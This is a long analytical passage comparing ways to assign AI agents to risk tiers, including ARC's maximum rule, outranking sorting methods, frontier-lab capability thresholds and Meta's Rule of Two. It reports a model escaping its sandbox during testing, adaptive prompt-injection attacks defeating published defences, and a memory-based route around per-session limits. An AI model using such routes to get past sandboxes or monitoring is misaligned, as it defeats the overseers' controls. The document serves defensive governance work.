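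## Does letting the worst factor decide solve the problem?

If an agent's highest factor score sets its tier, low scores can no longer offset a high one. But many harmless agents end up in the top tier, and the rule can't distinguish a dangerous combination of factors from a single high score. ARC, Liu and colleagues' framework for sorting agents into risk tiers, uses this rule, and its published scores show the drawbacks.

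### How ARC sets a tier

ARC rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Human involved in every action | Human can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | A whole function | The whole enterprise |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained workflows | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions |
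| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Runs fleets of agents |
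| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Combines data across sessions |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External or multi-tool paths |

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels. At level 1 the user directs every action, and at level 5 the user can only watch. ARC then averages the twelve ratings, leaving out any dimension that doesn't apply to that type of agent, and applies these rules:

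- **Tier 3 (high risk):** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.
- **Tier 2 (medium risk):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline agent out of tier 1.
- **Tier 1 (low risk):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Agents in tier 1 need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds controls such as a kill switch, and tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. Tier 3 agents may also need board approval. A system of several agents takes the highest tier of any member, so adding harmless agents can't dilute the effect of a risky one, although it can in Palo Alto Networks' formula.

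Liu and colleagues call their treatment of high scores a "critical dimension" approach. They also keep the average because, they write, it helps distinguish medium risk from low.

### The average never changes the tier

The average in fact does nothing. Every score is 1, 2 or 3, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \ge 1.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_i x_i \ge 2$$

Liu and colleagues could delete the average from their rules without changing any agent's tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and a highest score of 2 already puts the agent in tier 2, while a 3 puts it in tier 3. The rule for tier 1 doesn't need the average either, because an agent that scores 1 on everything averages exactly 1.

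The clause about borderline agents is hard to apply for the same reason. Every agent that meets the conditions for tier 1 averages exactly 1, so none is close to 1.5.

Without the average, ARC is a maximum rule that sets the tier to the top dimension score or the tier that the autonomy level requires, whichever is higher. Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ profiles. By the scores alone, one profile is in tier 1, 4,095 are in tier 2, and the other 527,345, or 99%, are in tier 3. Real agents won't be spread evenly over the profiles, but an agent can qualify as low risk only if it gets the lowest score on all twelve dimensions.

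### Seven profiles and an empty tier

Liu and colleagues' seven invented profiles show the rule at work.

| Agent type | Autonomy level | Average | Dimensions scoring 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | System reach, data egress paths | 3 |
| Physical agent | 5 | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 3 |
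| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 1.25 | None | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | None | 2 |
| Coding assistant | 1 | 1.17 | None | 2 |

Four agents are in tier 3, three are in tier 2 and none are in tier 1. The coding assistant is an autocomplete tool whose suggestions take effect only if a developer accepts them. Elsewhere in the framework, Liu and colleagues expect tools of this kind to be in tier 1. But this one remembers the current session and can see internal source code, so it scores 2 on two dimensions and goes into tier 2. It is hard to think of a useful agent that would qualify for tier 1, since working towards a goal over several steps normally takes some memory.

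The decision support tool is their main argument for the rule. Its average is below 1.5, and it is in tier 3 only because some tools of this type read regulated data, such as medical records. Liu and colleagues correctly point out that an average would mask this exposure. But the tool scores 1 for data egress, so its outputs are constrained, and a human makes the final decision. The rule still puts it in the same tier as the autonomous agent, which has four top scores and nobody supervising it in real time.

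The transaction agent is in tier 2 only because of its questionable score of 1 for action authority. Correcting that score to 3 would raise its average from 1.25 to 1.42, which would not change its tier under an averaging scheme with a cut-off at 1.5. Liu and colleagues call tier 2 "arguably the lowest risk level" for a transaction agent that deals with customers, and they expect added functions to raise its risk easily. As scored, though, an agent that handles payments is in the same tier as autocomplete, and a team that wants to keep it there only has to defend one rating.

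### Is the rule too strict?

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their approach could discourage useful products. Their example is ambient voice technology, software that listens to medical consultations and writes them up. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features, and Liu and colleagues credit it with large gains in clinical efficiency.

They reply that strict governance leads to better innovation in the long run. They argue that flagging a high-risk property early gives developers time to build guardrails, and that products built without regard to governance won't survive once binding laws take effect. They also defend the rule on principle, arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property.

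That principle holds for a property that is dangerous by itself, such as the power to make irreversible payments without approval. It is less convincing for long-term memory, which also scores 3 and puts an agent in the top tier even if the agent handles only public data and can't act on anything.

The argument about guardrails also has a gap, because a guardrail can reduce risk without lowering the tier. A hospital could stop its voice software from sending anything outside its own network, which would make a leak much less likely. But the software would still work with patients' records, so it would still score 3 for data sensitivity and stay in tier 3. The hospital may have good reasons to add the guardrail anyway.

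### X, Y and Z all reach the top

In the invented six-factor scheme, mail agent X, sandboxed planner Y and agent Z each have at least two scores of 3. If the highest score decides, all three go into tier 4. This fixes the additive scheme's worst mistake, since X now gets the strictest controls, but it doesn't distinguish the three agents. Removing the outbound channel makes a leak impossible, yet it still leaves Z in the same tier as X.

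Taking the maximum also ignores the combined risk from several medium scores. Suppose each 2 on ARC's scale means a 2% chance a year of a separate serious incident, each 3 means a 10% chance, and a 1 means no chance. An agent with twelve 2s has a $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or 22%, chance of at least one incident a year. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s has a 10% chance. ARC puts the first in tier 2 and the second in tier 3, while their averages, 2.00 and 1.17, rank them correctly. Adding scores is legitimate when the harms are separate, so a sum does better here.

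### How often does one wrong rating decide?

A rule that looks only at the highest score is very sensitive to ratings that are too high. Take a harmless agent that deserves no top score, and suppose the assessor has an independent chance $q$ of wrongly giving it one on each factor. With $n$ factors, the chance that it lands in the top tier is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For twelve factors and a 5% error rate, that is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

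| Number of factors | 1% error per factor | 5% error per factor | 10% error per factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% |
| 24 | 21% | 71% | 92% |

When the highest factor score decides the tier, each added factor gives the assessor another chance to make a mistake that decides it, so a more thorough rubric puts more harmless agents in the top tier. A sum is less vulnerable to a single mistake because adding factors usually dilutes each one.

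Errors probably aren't independent. A strict assessor may overrate several factors on the same agent, which concentrates the mistakes on fewer agents. If an assessor's errors always fell on the same agents, only 5% of harmless agents would be misplaced, however many factors there were. With twelve factors, the true figure is probably between 5% and 46%.

In return, the rule rarely fails to put an agent with several top scores in the top tier. If the assessor has an independent 5% chance of underrating each true 3, the rule misses an agent with four of them about six times in a million. It misses an agent with only one 5% of the time, assuming no other rating is too high.

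Requiring two top scores instead of one would cut the share of harmless agents that are misplaced from 46% to 12%, and requiring three would cut it to 2%. But either rule would miss an agent whose only top score is for a property that is dangerous by itself.

### A veto on fewer factors

A scheme can also keep its sum and add a few veto conditions, each of which sets a minimum tier for any agent that meets it. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that the builder of an index has to enforce such limits when combining the scores. Rescaling the indicators beforehand isn't enough, because an average would still let good scores make up for a failing one.

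With a 5% error rate, vetoes on three factors instead of twelve would misplace 14% of harmless agents. That is more manageable, but it could still create a lot of extra work, as the alarms for single vital signs did at the Portsmouth hospitals.

Finding the right factors is the harder problem. None of X's three dangerous properties should trigger a veto by itself. A veto on private data would also apply to Z, a veto on outbound channels would apply to agents with nothing confidential to send, and a veto on untrusted content would apply to every agent that summarises web pages.

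### Sorting by coalition

Decision theorists have developed rules between the sum and the maximum that require several factors to agree. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) describes a family of these rules derived from ELECTRE TRI, a sorting method from 1992. The simplest is majority rule sorting (MR-Sort).

MR-Sort gives each boundary between categories a profile, which is a list of limits, one per factor. The factors that meet their limits form a coalition, which is sufficient for the better category if their weights add up to at least a set threshold. A version with vetoes also blocks the better category if any single factor misses its limit by a large enough margin.

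In these methods, higher scores are usually better, and a candidate has to earn a place in a better category. For agents, lower scores are better, so an agent has to earn its place in a lower-risk tier. It gets there if and only if

$$\sum_{i:\,x_i \le b_i} w_i \ \ge\ \lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_i < v_i \ \text{ for every factor } i$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's score on factor $i$, $b_i$ is the limit, $w_i$ is the weight, $\lambda$ is the threshold and $v_i$ is the score at which that factor triggers a veto. With more than two tiers, the assessor starts at the lowest-risk tier and works upwards until the agent passes. An agent that never passes goes into the highest-risk tier.

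Suppose the six-factor scheme has only two tiers, standard and strict, and the limit on every factor is 1. The three leak factors each have a weight of 2, and planning, memory and learning each have a weight of 1. An agent needs 5 of the 9 points to qualify for the standard tier.

| Agent | Factors at or below the limit | Points | Tier without a veto | Tier with a veto at 3 on private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
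| Mail agent X | Planning, memory, learning | 3 | Strict | Strict |
| Sandboxed planner Y | Private data, untrusted content, outbound channel | 6 | Standard | Standard |
| Agent Z | Outbound channel, planning, memory, learning | 5 | Standard | Strict |

Without a veto, the rule gets all three right for leaks. It separates X from Z, which neither the sum nor the maximum could do. It also needs only an ordinal scale. Changing the top level's label from 3 to 5 made X and Y swap tiers under the sum, but it has no effect here because the rule checks only whether each factor meets its limit.

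The veto undoes part of this by sending Z back to the strict tier. A veto on a factor that is harmless by itself brings back the main fault of the maximum rule.

Low scores on irrelevant factors can still offset high ones. Three of Z's five points come from planning, memory and learning. If the company gave Z long-term memory, Z would have four points and move to the strict tier, although it still couldn't leak anything.

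### Two harms are too many for one set of weights

For leaks alone, the weights are correct if each leak factor has a weight of 1, every other factor has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1. A low score on any one leak factor is then enough to put an agent in the standard tier, as it should be, because a leak needs all three leak factors.

This stops working when a scheme has to cover a second harm. Suppose an agent can leak documents only if it has both private data ($D$) and an outbound channel ($O$), and can make a mistaken payment only if it has both payment access ($P$) and no supervision ($U$). An agent should get the standard tier only if it scores low on at least one factor in each pair.

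Low scores on $D$ and $P$ block both harms, and so do low scores on $O$ and $U$. Each of these pairs must therefore reach the threshold:

$$w_D + w_P \ge \lambda, \qquad w_O + w_U \ge \lambda$$

Low scores on $D$ and $O$ block only the leak, and low scores on $P$ and $U$ block only the payment, so these pairs must fall short:

$$w_D + w_O < \lambda, \qquad w_P + w_U < \lambda$$

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the four weights total at least $2\lambda$. Adding the other two shows that they total less than $2\lambda$, so no weights can satisfy all four inequalities. Ersek Uyanık gives a mirror-image case, in which the only sufficient pairs are factors 1 and 2 and factors 3 and 4.

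The non-compensatory sorting model, which Bouyssou and Marchant set out in 2007, avoids the problem by dropping the weights. The user instead lists the sufficient coalitions directly. Any list is allowed as long as adding a factor to a sufficient coalition never makes it insufficient.

That freedom leaves many lists to choose from: four factors allow 168, and seven allow about 2.4 trillion. An expert can settle on one by answering questions about individual coalitions, since each answer can settle many others. To test whether low scores on $D$ and $P$ are enough, for instance, the analyst describes an agent with low scores on those two factors and high scores on the rest, and asks the expert which tier it belongs in. This is feasible with six factors, which have 64 coalitions, but harder with twelve, which have 4,096. Ersek Uyanık develops algorithms that reduce the number of questions.

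Ersek Uyanık advises against asking people for weights, since the same weights mean different things in different models. It is better to have experts place example agents in tiers and then infer the rule from those placements. Researchers have inferred MR-Sort rules from past decisions this way, for instance to predict a standard rating that doctors give patients before surgery.

### Softer limits in ELECTRE TRI

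In MR-Sort, an agent that misses a limit by one point gets nothing for that factor. The full ELECTRE TRI method gives partial credit. With lower scores better, the credit for factor $i$ is

$$C_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \le b_i + q_i\\[2pt] \dfrac{b_i + p_i - x_i}{p_i - q_i} & \text{if } b_i + q_i < x_i < b_i + p_i\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } x_i \ge b_i + p_i \end{cases}$$

where $q_i$ is an overshoot small enough to ignore and $p_i$ is one large enough to lose all credit. The weighted sum of these credits is $C$, with weights that add up to 1. Beyond $p_i$, an objection $D_i$ rises from 0 to 1, which it reaches at an overshoot of $v_i$. An objection counts only when it is bigger than $C$, and then it lowers the result:

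$$\sigma = C \prod_{i:\,D_i > C} \frac{1-D_i}{1-C}$$

The agent passes if $\sigma$ is at least $\lambda$, which is usually between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose the number of tools has a weight of 0.3 and a limit of 10, with $q = 2$, $p = 6$ and $v = 20$. The agent meets its limits on everything else, and $\lambda$ is 0.6.

| Tools | Credit for tools | $C$ | Objection | $\sigma$ | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
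| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.925 | Yes |
| 23 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 27 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 | No |
| 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | No |

An agent slightly over the limit gets a small penalty, and one far over it is disqualified whatever its other scores are. The tier still changes suddenly, though, because an agent that passes with 26 tools fails with 27.

Ersek Uyanık counts $3n + np + 1$ parameters in ELECTRE TRI for $n$ factors and $p$ categories, so a scheme with ARC's twelve dimensions and three tiers would need 73. Ersek Uyanık knew of no rigorous method for getting them by questioning experts directly. For agent tiers, where outcome data are scarce, MR-Sort or a short list of coalitions seems more realistic.

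### Thresholds for each kind of harm

The leading AI laboratories also let one high result decide, but they apply the rule to kinds of harm rather than to properties of an agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains of model capability, each with two thresholds.

| Domain | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices real help in making known threats | Helps experts create dangerous new threats, or makes a biological threat without human help | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release |
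| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks by automating attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | Breaks into many hardened systems through unknown flaws, or plans and runs novel attacks alone | The same, plus protection against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Equals a capable engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

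A model that reaches High in biology needs the biological safeguards even if it is very weak at hacking, because there is no total score. At Critical, safeguards have to be in place during development as well as before release.

OpenAI's approach avoids much of what goes wrong with ARC's rule. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it can identify a plausible chain of events leading to severe harm, so a high rating indicates a danger, not just one ingredient of it. With three domains, a 5% error rate in each gives false alarms 14% of the time, compared with 46% under ARC's rule. OpenAI's safeguards also differ by domain, whereas every agent in ARC's top tier faces the same level of governance.

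The framework considers how capabilities combine as well as which domain is worst. It lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, as an area for further research with no threshold of its own. But OpenAI warns that a model with both this ability and strong hacking skills could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

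Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used domain thresholds too. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets separate "critical capability levels" for areas such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Like OpenAI, both companies tie the response to the domain, and none of the three adds up results across domains to get a tier.

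### OpenAI's first Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Meeting either of two conditions is enough for a Critical rating in cyber capability, so OpenAI didn't have to average anything even within that domain.

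The evidence came from several tests. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. In another test, Astra took over a hardened browser, escaped from its sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

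OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September with monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the model uses tools.

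The threshold required OpenAI to respond but didn't determine how. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, had pointed out that the framework didn't specify those safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed and whether Astra had them, less than a month after announcing that Astra might be Critical. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

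OpenAI warned that the new checks could slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also initially limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, which restricted defenders as well as attackers.

A Critical rating also describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and the company deploying the model decides which tools and access it gets. Like a benchmark score, the rating therefore doesn't distinguish mail agent X from agent Z.

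## How can a scheme take combinations into account?

A scheme can take combinations into account by listing the ways an agent could cause harm and choosing a rule that fits each one. An average of the factors doesn't fit harms that need several conditions at once, or harms that need only one of several conditions.

### Matching the rule to the harm pathway

If a harm needs every condition in its pathway, its probability is a product:

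$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Each $p_i$ is the chance that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker's email reaches mail agent X this year, a 10% chance that X obeys it, an 80% chance that X then finds something confidential, and a 90% chance that the message gets out. The chance of a leak is the product of these, 3.6%. If the company closes the outbound channel, the last probability becomes zero, and so does the chance of a leak. The average of the four numbers would fall only from 58% to 35%.

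Companies rarely know these probabilities, but they can take the minimum of the ratings instead, which is a rougher rule. It is cautious because a harm that needs several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them, which is 10% in this example. da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe the same idea in agronomy, where the nutrient in shortest supply limits how much a crop grows.

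If any one of several independent conditions is enough for the harm, the formula is

$$P(\text{harm}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The maximum can serve as a rough substitute for the combined probability, but it understates the risk. If three routes to the same harm each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, while the maximum is 10%. Adding the three gives 30%, which is slightly too high but much closer. A sum therefore works well when the numbers are small probabilities and any one route is enough to cause the harm.

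Taking the minimum of the three leak factors separates X from planner Y and agent Z. But those factors also allow other harms, and each of those harms needs its own minimum.

| Harm | Factors it needs | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals confidential mail | Private data, untrusted content, outbound channel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An attacker sends scam emails from the manager's account | Untrusted content, outbound channel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
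| The agent mails a confidential file to the wrong person by mistake | Private data, outbound channel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An attacker gets a false statement into a summary | Untrusted content | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the highest of the four results set the tier, Z would be in the same tier as X again, because a false summary would count as much as a stolen contract. The scheme therefore needs a severity rating for each harm, or separate controls for each, as in OpenAI's framework. The table still leaves out anything Y might do if it escaped its sandbox.

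Taking the minimum also requires a 2 to mean the same on every factor. If a 2 for private data is enough for a serious leak but a 2 for the outbound channel isn't, comparing the two numbers makes little sense. A scheme can avoid this problem by checking only whether the agent meets each condition.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses yes-or-no conditions to turn the lethal trifecta into a limit on what an agent may do. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

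- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text available to the model. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

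X has all three. Meta describes an almost identical email agent and gives three ways to make it comply with the rule: let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it without access to real data, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. The third option turns X into Z. Planning, memory and learning don't appear in the rule, so low scores on them can't hide the combination.

Property C is broader than the trifecta's outbound channel, since it includes actions such as deleting a file. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this because the trifecta covers only stolen data. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data.

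Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can write to and communicate with only systems that aren't sensitive, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but if B includes every system where an attacker could do serious damage, the rule is nearly true by definition. The hard part is then deciding which systems belong in B. A company might not think of its public events calendar as sensitive until someone uses an agent to cancel every event on it.

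Even when applied perfectly, the rule covers only one kind of danger. Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, an agent that reads only trusted instructions and can wire money passes because it has only properties B and C, but it could still pay the wrong supplier.

### Can't the agent just refuse?

The rule would be unnecessary if agents could reliably recognise malicious instructions. According to mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), AI labs and app developers were still suggesting a few months earlier that they could fix prompt injection.

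Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from that autumn in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Their attacks adapted to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants got past all the defences.

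*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for doubt. If an agent receives exactly the same information in two situations, and an action is appropriate in one but serves an attacker in the other, then whatever the agent does will be wrong in one of them. For example, an email may say that the manager has approved sending out a contract, and an agent with no way to check can't tell whether that statement is true or forged.

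The theorem applies only where such a pair exists, and it doesn't show that every deployment has one. It doesn't rule out a safe mail agent, because a trusted way to confirm the approval would remove the ambiguity. But it suggests that a more capable model isn't enough if the information it needs is missing. The Claude models that resisted all 720 attempts in Trajectory Labs' test may still face this problem in some settings.

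### What counts as a session?

The properties an agent has can change during a task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant whose broad GitHub access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A score based on everything the token allows would overstate what this task requires, but a score based on the task alone would leave out access that an attacker could use.

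Their proposal is to start an agent with few permissions and let it request more, at a cost that rises as it approaches a forbidden combination. If $\phi$ is the share of a combination's properties that the session has already had, the multiplier is

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

For the Rule of Two, one property gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. The system always refuses the third. Under an additive score, the third property adds the same amount as the first. The proposal also weights power at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Parkinson and colleagues describe the resulting cost as an administrative signal, not an estimate of probability or loss, and they haven't yet tested how well it works.

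In their version, a property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission. This makes sense for private data, because the agent still has what it read. Otherwise, it could read a contract, give up access and then open an outbound channel, which would make the limit useless.

But the order matters, so their version seems too strict. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and then switch to internal systems with its communication turned off, so it can't send out what it reads there. Parkinson and colleagues' rule would refuse the switch because the session would have had all three properties at some point.

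Meta doesn't specify whether writing to the agent's own memory counts as changing state. If it doesn't, an agent could save an attacker's instruction in a session with A and B and follow it in a later session with B and C, even though each session satisfies the rule.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's product

Some schemes multiply factor scores instead of listing combinations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses this formula:

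$$\text{Risk} = \text{Criticality} \times \text{Autonomy} \times \text{Permission} \times \text{Impact}$$

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and impact is the most harm one adverse event could plausibly cause. The text refers to a five-point scale, but the scoring table has three levels, from 1 for low to 3 for high. A tool that suggests marketing content scores 1 on everything, so its product is 1. An agent that can change access policies on live systems scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The document gives its total as 48, but the product is 54. (No four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48.)

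The CBRA formula multiplies its scores, but it ranks systems exactly as an additive score would if it gave 0 points for low, 0.63 for medium and 1 for high. This is because multiplying scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The lowest score is 1, so no factor can bring the risk to zero. The formula therefore can't represent an outbound channel that matters only when the agent has something confidential to send.

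Unlike a plain sum, the product also gives a balanced profile a higher score than an uneven one with the same total. Scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 and scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 both add up to 8, but their products are 9 and 16. This ranking is right if the harm needs all four factors, but if two high scores are enough, the product understates the danger of the uneven profile even more than a sum would.

None of the four factors measures exposure to untrusted content, so X would get the same score if it read mail only from trusted colleagues. The formula also in effect counts permission and autonomy twice, because impact is the worst harm possible "given the permissions and autonomy you granted".

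The Cloud Security Alliance advises users to keep the four separate scores, because two systems with the same total can have very different risks. This is good advice, as 81 profiles share only 15 possible totals. The Alliance describes its low, medium and high tiers by the consequences of failure and gives no numerical cut-offs, so two companies could agree on every factor score and still choose different tiers.

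### Cox's objections to multiplying

Besides risk matrices, Cox criticised a formula for terrorism risk in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). In this formula, threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage.

One objection is that the formula ignores correlations between its inputs. Suppose threat and vulnerability are each 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, so both average 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.25 chance of a successful attack. But if the two are always high together, the average chance is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. If one is always high when the other is low, it is 0.09.

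In AI agents, autonomy and permissions could be correlated positively or negatively. A careful company might require approval for exactly those tools that can do damage. Autonomy would then be low wherever permissions were high, and multiplying the overall ratings for the two would overstate the risk. A careless company might instead give its most autonomous agents the most access.

Cox also objected to treating an intelligent attacker's choices as a fixed probability. Attackers look for weak targets, so threat depends on vulnerability, and fixing one system may send them to another. If a company lowers the score of its best-known mail agent, attackers may turn to the meeting scheduler. The formula also doesn't show where defence spending would do the most good, because that depends on what each fix costs and how many systems it protects.

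These objections apply to multiplying separate overall ratings, not to all multiplication. Multiplying conditional probabilities along one pathway avoids the correlation problem, because each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

### What if nobody reads the approval request?

Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply impact by autonomy in their Degree of Autonomy score and then add tool points. Take an agent with the highest impact, 10, the full 20 tool points, and an autonomy of 1, which means that a person approves every action. Its score is

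$$R = 0.6 \times (10 \times 1) + 0.4 \times 20 = 14.0$$

The middle tier starts at 15.2, so this agent is in the lowest tier. No other agent with an autonomy of 1 can score higher. Four tools with irreversible effects, such as wire transfers, are enough for the full 20 points, yet the agent would need only a check on its outputs before release.

That is reasonable if approval works. Lowering autonomy from 5 to 1 cuts the product by 80%, as if approval stopped four out of five harmful actions. If people approved requests without checking them carefully and stopped only one in five harmful actions, the equivalent autonomy would be 4 and the score would be 32.0, in the strictest tier.

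Lowering such an agent's impact rating from 10 as well would give credit for the same approval twice, even though Narayanan and Nagaraj's benchmark for a 10 assumes that nobody confirms the action.

People may approve these requests without reviewing them carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. A company could check by mixing in a few harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should reject. Meta also lists a user "blindly confirming a warning" as a way its rule can fail, and it acknowledges that human approval is poorly suited to background processes.

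### A weight for every combination

The Choquet integral is a more general version of the weighted sum that gives a weight to every group of factors as well as to every single one. Corrente and colleagues used it in their comparison of innovation in Europe. They allowed interactions only between pairs, which gives

$$\text{Ch}(x) = \sum_i m_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,\min(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $m_i$ is the weight of factor $i$ by itself, and $m_{ij}$ is the amount the pair adds or takes away. If $m_{ij}$ is positive, the two factors together count for more than the sum of their separate weights, and if it is negative, they overlap and count for less.

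The table compares three versions with two factors. The plain sum gives each factor a weight of 0.5. The version for factors that matter mainly in combination gives each a weight of 0.1, with a pair weight of 0.8. The version for overlapping factors gives each a weight of 0.8, with a pair weight of −0.6.

| Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Plain sum | Factors need each other | Factors overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
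| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Private data and an outbound channel would suit the fourth column, because one without the other adds little risk of a leak. OWASP's natural-language control and use of context might suit the last column, because they nearly always rise together. With the right weights, the Choquet integral can also reproduce the minimum, where all the capabilities are needed, the maximum, where any one is enough, and the cases in between.

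Finding the weights is difficult. The empty group always has a weight of 0 and the full group a weight of 1, which leaves $2^n - 2$ weights to set for $n$ factors, or 62 for six factors and 4,094 for twelve. Corrente and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask people for so many numbers directly, partly because the meaning of each one is hard to explain, so they infer the weights from experts' comparisons.

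With interactions only between pairs, there are 20 free weights for six factors and 77 for twelve. Corrente and colleagues regard pairs as generally enough to represent a person's preferences. But they aren't enough to represent the risk of a leak, which needs three conditions. If an agent with all three scores 1, the weights of the three possible pairs must satisfy

$$\mu_{12} + \mu_{13} + \mu_{23} = 1 + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 \ge 1$$

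where $\mu_{12}$ is the score of an agent that fully meets conditions 1 and 2 but not 3. At least one kind of agent with only two conditions must therefore score a third or more, although none of them can leak anything. X would still rank above Z, but Z might rank above an agent that is just as unable to leak. A three-way weight fixes this, if someone knows that it's needed.

### Looking up the answer

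A table needs no formula, because experts can judge each combination directly. CVSS 4.0, a system for rating software flaws, partly works this way. FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from the groups, and FIRST turned their comparisons into a ranking and then into scores.

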